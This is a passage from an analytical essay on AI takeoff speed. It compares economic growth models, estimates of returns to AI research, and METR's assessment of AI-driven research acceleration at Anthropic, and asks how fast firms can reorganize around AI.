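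Bayesian Investor thinks both are about to happen. On this view, σ stops mattering once human labor is no longer the bottleneck. Robots that can do general work as well as a typical person would arrive around 2030, and growth would reach at least 30 percent by 2040. The argument is consistent, because Jones and Tonetti's model would produce very fast growth on these assumptions. But it depends on the robot forecast, and the main evidence offered for that forecast is AI's rapid progress on software and other cognitive tasks.

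Tasks that people still do could also matter more than Bayesian Investor allows. He concedes that something may prevent the automation of dementia care or sports, but argues that the economy can expand without them. That is true of building factories but less true of GDP, because people would spend a growing share of their income on whatever stayed scarce, and slow progress in producing it would hold down measured growth.

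A stronger objection is that the past may be a poor guide. No earlier general-purpose technology could take over research, and Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents could do long tasks. Coey also doubts that the relationship between research spending and new ideas will stay the same if AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work.

Jones and Tonetti partly allow for a break with the past in their computer-industry simulation. They describe their two simulations as extremes, but AI could improve faster than computers did, so the computer-industry simulation is not really an upper limit.

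Coey's last objection is that, in the model, a machine can replace a worker at a task but never make the worker better at it. The customer-support agents studied by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond resolved 15 percent more problems an hour with AI suggestions. If AI kept making people better at bottleneck tasks, productivity at those tasks would grow faster. Jones and Tonetti chose their figure of 0.5 percent a year for human improvement partly by introspection. Raising it to 2 percent would also raise the growth rate that the economy falls back to if some tasks always need people.

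### Where reorganization enters the models

Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing a task. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a tractor guided by GPS. The model treats each change as a switch to a cheaper procedure for the same task. The model also lets workers move from automated tasks to the remaining ones.

But in the model, both changes are free and immediate. A firm switches to a machine on the day it becomes cheaper, without retraining anyone or running two systems side by side. The model also omits the productivity J-curve and the delays when work waits for sign-off.

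The historical rate of automation includes some of this delay, because Jones and Tonetti told ChatGPT to consider how many firms had automated a task, not just whether a suitable machine existed. A forecaster who extends the rate of 1.7 percent a year into the future therefore assumes that firms will take about as long to adopt machines as they did in the past. A forecaster who replaces it with a faster rate, based on what AI can do, removes that delay and has to add a new estimate of it.

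The fixed list of tasks is a more serious limitation. Jones and Tonetti asked for tasks that firms did both in 1950 and today, which excluded any task that firms had learned to do without. In a model where tasks are complements, dropping a task has the same effect on output as making it infinitely productive. When the claims office lets simple files skip the sign-off desk, it removes a weak link that AI could not have removed. If firms can redesign work to avoid many tasks that machines do badly, growth could be faster than the model predicts, even if AI improves no faster.

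Economists have begun to include the cost of adoption in their models. In *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues include a fixed cost for each task a firm automates, such as the cost of training a model on the firm's own data. A large firm can spread this cost over more work, so it automates first. For computer vision, they project that 23 percent of US firms, accounting for 60 percent of employment, will have automated by 2035.

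Their fixed cost is technical, but a forecaster could treat the cost of reorganizing the same way. A large insurer and a small one might each spend a year redesigning how they settle claims, but the large one would spread the cost over many more claims. Automation would then stall once only small firms were left to automate, unless they could buy a finished design.

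## Judging takeoff speed: AI research and the wider economy

The history of electric motors and business computers suggests a simple argument that AI takeoff will be slow: firms need years to reorganize around a new technology, and AI can't have an overwhelming influence until they do.

This is a reasonable argument about economic takeoff. Capability takeoff, a rapid rise in what AI systems can do, only requires AI research to speed up. A handful of companies do most of that research, so an insurer's habits don't affect it.

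In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect AI companies to automate their own research before most other work. The research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. The companies know their own working methods well, and the first to automate gains a large advantage over its competitors. They can also use a better model for research almost as soon as they have it.

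AI companies have so far changed their methods quickly. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. Cotton mills in North Carolina took about twenty years to make a similar switch to electricity.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds models both kinds of takeoff together. It is "compute-centric" because it forecasts AI's abilities from the computing power, or compute, that companies use to train AI. The central quantity is effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a company uses ten times as many chips and its algorithms need a third as many calculations for the same result, its effective compute rises thirtyfold.

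The model works as a loop:

1. Companies buy more and better chips and improve their algorithms, so effective compute grows.
2. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of cognitive tasks.
3. AI does those tasks in the wider economy and in research on chips and software.
4. Higher output pays for more chips, and faster research improves both chips and software, which raises effective compute again.

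Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to the point when it can do all of them. Suppose the second point requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years. If, after two years, AI's help with research raises growth to a hundredfold a year, takeoff lasts three years. Davidson thought takeoff was about as likely as not to last less than three years.

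The forecast depends heavily on step 2, where forecasters have to assume how much effective compute it takes to do 20 percent of tasks and how much it takes to do all of them. Nobody has measured either number. Step 3 has the same problem as every forecast based on task counts, because the share of tasks AI can do doesn't measure how much it speeds up the work.

### Why task shares mislead inside a lab

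Suppose a lab's researchers spend 40 percent of their time coding, and AI takes over 90 percent of that coding and does it ten times as fast. The lab could truthfully announce that AI writes 90 percent of its code, but that code used to take only 36 percent of research time. The same research now takes 0.64 + 0.036, or about 0.68, of the time it used to, so research goes about 1.5 times as fast.

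If AI wrote the same code instantly, a lab's research would go only 1.56 times as fast. To double the lab's speed, AI would have to do 56 percent of all research work ten times faster, including a lot of work that isn't coding, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

Anthropic has published a better measure than the share of its code written by AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes how the company sorted its research on models into 378 kinds of task and weighted them by staff time. According to Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1 percent of this work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 percent in August.

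That is a remarkable change in five months, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research went. If the 26 percent took no human time and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps people with the other 74 percent, or lower, because people still have to supervise the AI and check its work.

Counting output can overstate how much AI speeds up work. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers wrote eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if engineers used to spend half their time on other work that every piece of code requires, their code output could at most double, however fast the coding became. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that engineers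 are writing a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered with before, some of which may be worth little.

### When faster research keeps getting faster

A one-time speed-up of 1.5 or even 3 times would make future AI systems arrive sooner without starting an explosion. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next one enough to make up for it being harder to find.

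Researchers express this condition with a number called r, the returns to research effort. It is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The usual calculation assumes that AI already does all the research and that the lab's stock of chips is fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the lab can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because the larger workforce more than makes up for the greater difficulty of finding further improvements, and slows down if r is below 1.

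Chan and colleagues write the growth rate of software quality, A, as:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β), where r = λ/β

Here λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant. The table uses this formula with β set to 1 and a first doubling time of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues' estimate of the recent pace.

| r | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for all five doublings |
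|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.8 months | 30 months |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 23 months |
| 1.2 | 2.6 months | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 11 days | 9 months |

The last two rows match the range of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 estimates. Chan and colleagues report central values for these estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. The 90 percent intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2), and two include values below 1.

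Using the average of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. If we extend their calculation, progress becomes infinite after about 19 months, so the formula must stop applying before then. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

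Their average value for λ is 1.4, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace. That is hard to believe, since researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's efforts, and in most models of research λ is at most 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, reaching ten times today's pace would take about two years.

A more serious weakness is that the estimates of r come from a period when companies were rapidly adding chips, and some of the progress counted as better software may have depended on those chips. If so, r would be lower for a lab whose stock of chips stayed the same. But the estimates also mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. The evidence makes an explosion plausible, but it can't establish that r is above 1.

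### Before AI can do all of the research

Labs have not automated all their research, so a forecaster also needs to know what happens before they do. Tadepalli's paper, published in October 2026, separates two kinds of progress that r combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

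If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit overall progress, as in Jones and Tonetti's model of the whole economy. If only capability improves, the lab has to spread the same number of AI researchers over more and more tasks. A rising share of automated tasks therefore can't produce an explosion by itself, even if that share gets arbitrarily close to 100 percent.

Tadepalli estimates how fast AI capability improves from METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Under his assumptions, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. He attributes a little under half of the trend to better software and counts only that part.

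The resulting returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must be above 1. He then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both improve fast enough (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges he drew from only represent the spread of published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80 percent of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than learning all his other inputs combined.

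His figure for capability is probably less reliable than it looks. It comes from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, so he has to assume that these tasks represent AI research and that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Persuading a colleague to abandon a failing project may take only ten minutes, but no test of this kind includes it. Exposure scores based on O\*NET's task lists have much the same problem.

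A July 2026 paper by Davidson and three co-authors, *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, considers automating research on chips as well as software. As Chan and colleagues summarize it, automating both fast enough could in principle cause explosive growth even if some tasks remain hard to automate. The paper also gives conditions under which economic output would explode along with AI research. Chan and colleagues note that we lack data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate and how much they will slow the rest.

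### Experiments and training runs

A lab with a million AI researchers still needs chips to test their ideas. Those ideas could end up waiting for chips, just as faster drafting in the claims office only made files wait longer for sign-off.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a formula in which software progress is proportional to:

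(research labor)^0.55 × (compute for research)^0.45

With this formula, if the lab's number of chips stays the same, ten times as much labor makes progress only 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it 12.6 times as fast. If labor and experiments couldn't replace each other at all, extra labor would add nothing once the chips were fully in use.

Chan and colleagues find that the limited data available rule out an explosion driven by software alone if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But labs can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and better predictions would reduce the need for large experiments. Tadepalli's model leaves out the possible need for larger experiments, so his 49 percent could be too high.

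Data could also run short. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check them quickly, but in biology, checking an attempt may require a slow laboratory experiment.

Takeoff speed is also limited by how long it takes to use one AI system to build the next, which Ord (2026) calls the generation time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he shows that progress cannot shoot up toward infinity unless this time shrinks rapidly toward zero. Training runs for the largest models can take three months or more. In the table above, an r of 1.9 leads to doublings that take days, which would be possible only if most improvements no longer had to wait for a new training run. Labs can make some improvements to an existing model after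 its initial training, but it isn't clear how far that can go.

Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. If A starts at 10 and grows at a rate of A × log(A), it reaches about 520 after one unit of time and about 24 million after two, but it always stays finite. A forecaster therefore can't conclude that growth will become infinite just because it is accelerating, though the difference might not matter much to anyone living through it.

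### What METR found at Anthropic

The best direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

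The public case for this depends mostly on an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details.

| METR's estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
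| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The figure for all developers could be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than competitors' models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI's help accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other causes were more important in late 2025.

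Outsiders can detect a speed-up in AI progress more easily than they can tell whether automation caused it, because progress can also accelerate without automation. Epoch AI found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have invented these models without AI's help.

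METR based its attribution largely on evidence missing from the public version, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the redactions. Nobody else can check the work, so readers have to trust METR on the attribution and the bottlenecks, the two questions that matter most for takeoff. This trust seems reasonable, because Anthropic did not pay METR and METR was free to disclose which of its findings depended on redacted evidence.

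Anthropic's statements have moved in the same direction. Its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of that report, Anthropic called it plausible that the speedup had already passed 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

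*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in early November Anthropic stated in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it. The threshold also covers progress that the company only expects, so Anthropic's statement does not independently confirm METR's measurement.

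Forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), AI experts gave a median probability of 20.5 percent to a threefold acceleration, and superforecasters gave 18 percent, even assuming that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

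Cotra explains that AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If each used to contribute half, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If labor and experiments matter equally for software, tripling its progress through labor alone takes nine times (3²) as much labor.

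Cotra estimates four to nine times for the initial doubling, then raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. If the acceleration keeps compounding, she thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Staff estimates add little to the case for a large speed-up. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. More recent informal reports from staff put it at about twelve times. But METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

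In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) instead disputes the 80 percent, arguing that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, tripling software progress takes about 7.4 times as much labor if research compute stays on its old path, but only three times as much if compute triples too. Tadepalli calculates that AI then accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

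He infers the extra compute from the company's incentives, so he is objecting to METR's attribution without offering a better measurement. The disagreement is also partly about how to divide credit, because a gain that needs both labor and compute, like the claims office's 14 extra files, has no natural division between the two.

Takeoff speed depends partly on whether the acceleration comes from better software or more chips. A lab can copy better software to all its chips in a day, but it has to wait for more chips and the data centers to hold them. If the acceleration depends on more chips, it can't compound nearly as fast as Cotra's extrapolation assumes.

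Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research. These figures would do more to settle the dispute than more announcements about the share of code that AI writes. Chan and four co-authors had proposed a wider set of such measures in March 2026.

### Four combinations of takeoff

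A fast capability takeoff doesn't guarantee a fast economic one, and the reverse is also possible.

| | Slow economic takeoff | Fast economic takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow capability takeoff** | AI improves steadily, and firms reorganize over decades | Firms suddenly make use of abilities that AI has had for years |
| **Fast capability takeoff** | Labs have superhuman AI while most firms still work in the old way | AI helps firms reorganize, or new firms built around AI replace them |

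The first combination most resembles electrification. The second is the least likely, but it could happen. Suppose AI could already settle most insurance claims, but the law required a person to sign each one. If lawmakers dropped that rule everywhere in the same year, the industry could change quickly without any recent breakthrough in AI.

Evidence from late 2026 fits the third combination best. Progress at one leading lab has roughly doubled, while US productivity is growing at about 2 percent a year. Many AI researchers also seem to expect a long gap. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labor was 2116. Such answers are not very reliable, since changing how a question is framed can move them by 10 to 15 years, but framing alone can't explain a gap of 69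 years.

The fourth combination requires firms to put AI to use extremely quickly. Under Jones and Tonetti's assumptions, GDP could eventually rise by about 140 percent if AI did all cognitive work, the freed workers moved to other jobs, and firms could add equipment. The table spreads this gain evenly over different periods and adds it to ordinary growth of 2 percent a year.

| Years for the whole economy to adapt | GDP growth per year | Time for output to double |
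|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.5% | 3.6 years |
| 10 | 11.3% | 6.5 years |
| 20 | 6.6% | 10.9 years |
| 40 | 4.3% | 16.6 years |

The AI is the same in every row. Only the five-year row meets Christiano's standard of a doubling within four years, and he would still call it a slow takeoff because output never doubles within a single year. AI would also have to take over physical work for growth to continue at such rates after the first 140 percent, and that would require building robots.

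### Could stronger AI reorganize firms?

In the table, the time to adapt doesn't depend on the AI, which may be wrong. Good enough AI could do some of the reorganizing and test new arrangements in simulation before anyone changed jobs.

Suppose an insurer's redesign takes two years, with six months each for planning, software development, staff training and regulatory approval. Much stronger AI makes planning and software development ten times faster and halves the training time, but approval still takes six months.

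| Stage | Months now | Months with much stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 6 | 0.6 |
| Software | 6 | 0.6 |
| Staff training | 6 | 3 |
| Regulator's approval | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 24 | 10.2 |

The redesign goes 2.4 times as fast, and the regulator now accounts for more than half the time. Making the AI a hundred times better at planning and software would save only another month. The regulator could use AI too, as Chan and colleagues recommend for governments in general, but the law may require it to wait, for example during a fixed period for objections.

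Physical limits have the same effect. AI might design a vaccine very quickly, but people would still have to manufacture it, ship it and give it to each patient. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI far beyond human ability might not greatly speed up technological progress in general, because it takes time to run experiments, obtain specialized materials and comply with regulation.

Stronger AI would probably speed up reorganization a great deal in software, advertising and much office work, but far less in medicine, construction and heavily regulated finance.

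### What the historical evidence applies to

The evidence from factories and business computers is most relevant to claims that infer economic output directly from what AI can do. If a forecaster predicts a boom within two years of AI matching human experts, the cotton mills and ERP systems are good reasons to ask who will redesign the work and how long that will take. They are weaker evidence for a delay of several decades, because the price of power caused some of the long delay in electrification.

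They are also slightly relevant to the labs, which have had to change how their staff review work and choose projects as they delegate coding to AI. But the rise from 1 to 26 percent in five months suggests that these changes take a lab months, not decades.

The history has no bearing on whether r is above 1. In the 1890s, General Electric already ran its own works on electric motors while most factories still used steam, but its motors could not design better motors. We cannot learn how quickly ideas in AI research get harder to find, or how many experiments a good idea takes, from how fast mills replaced their shafts or how much it cost to install SAP's software.

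It also doesn't apply to effects of AI that don't depend on firms reorganizing. For example, someone can use a new model to break into an insurer's computers even if the insurer hasn't redesigned its claims department around AI.
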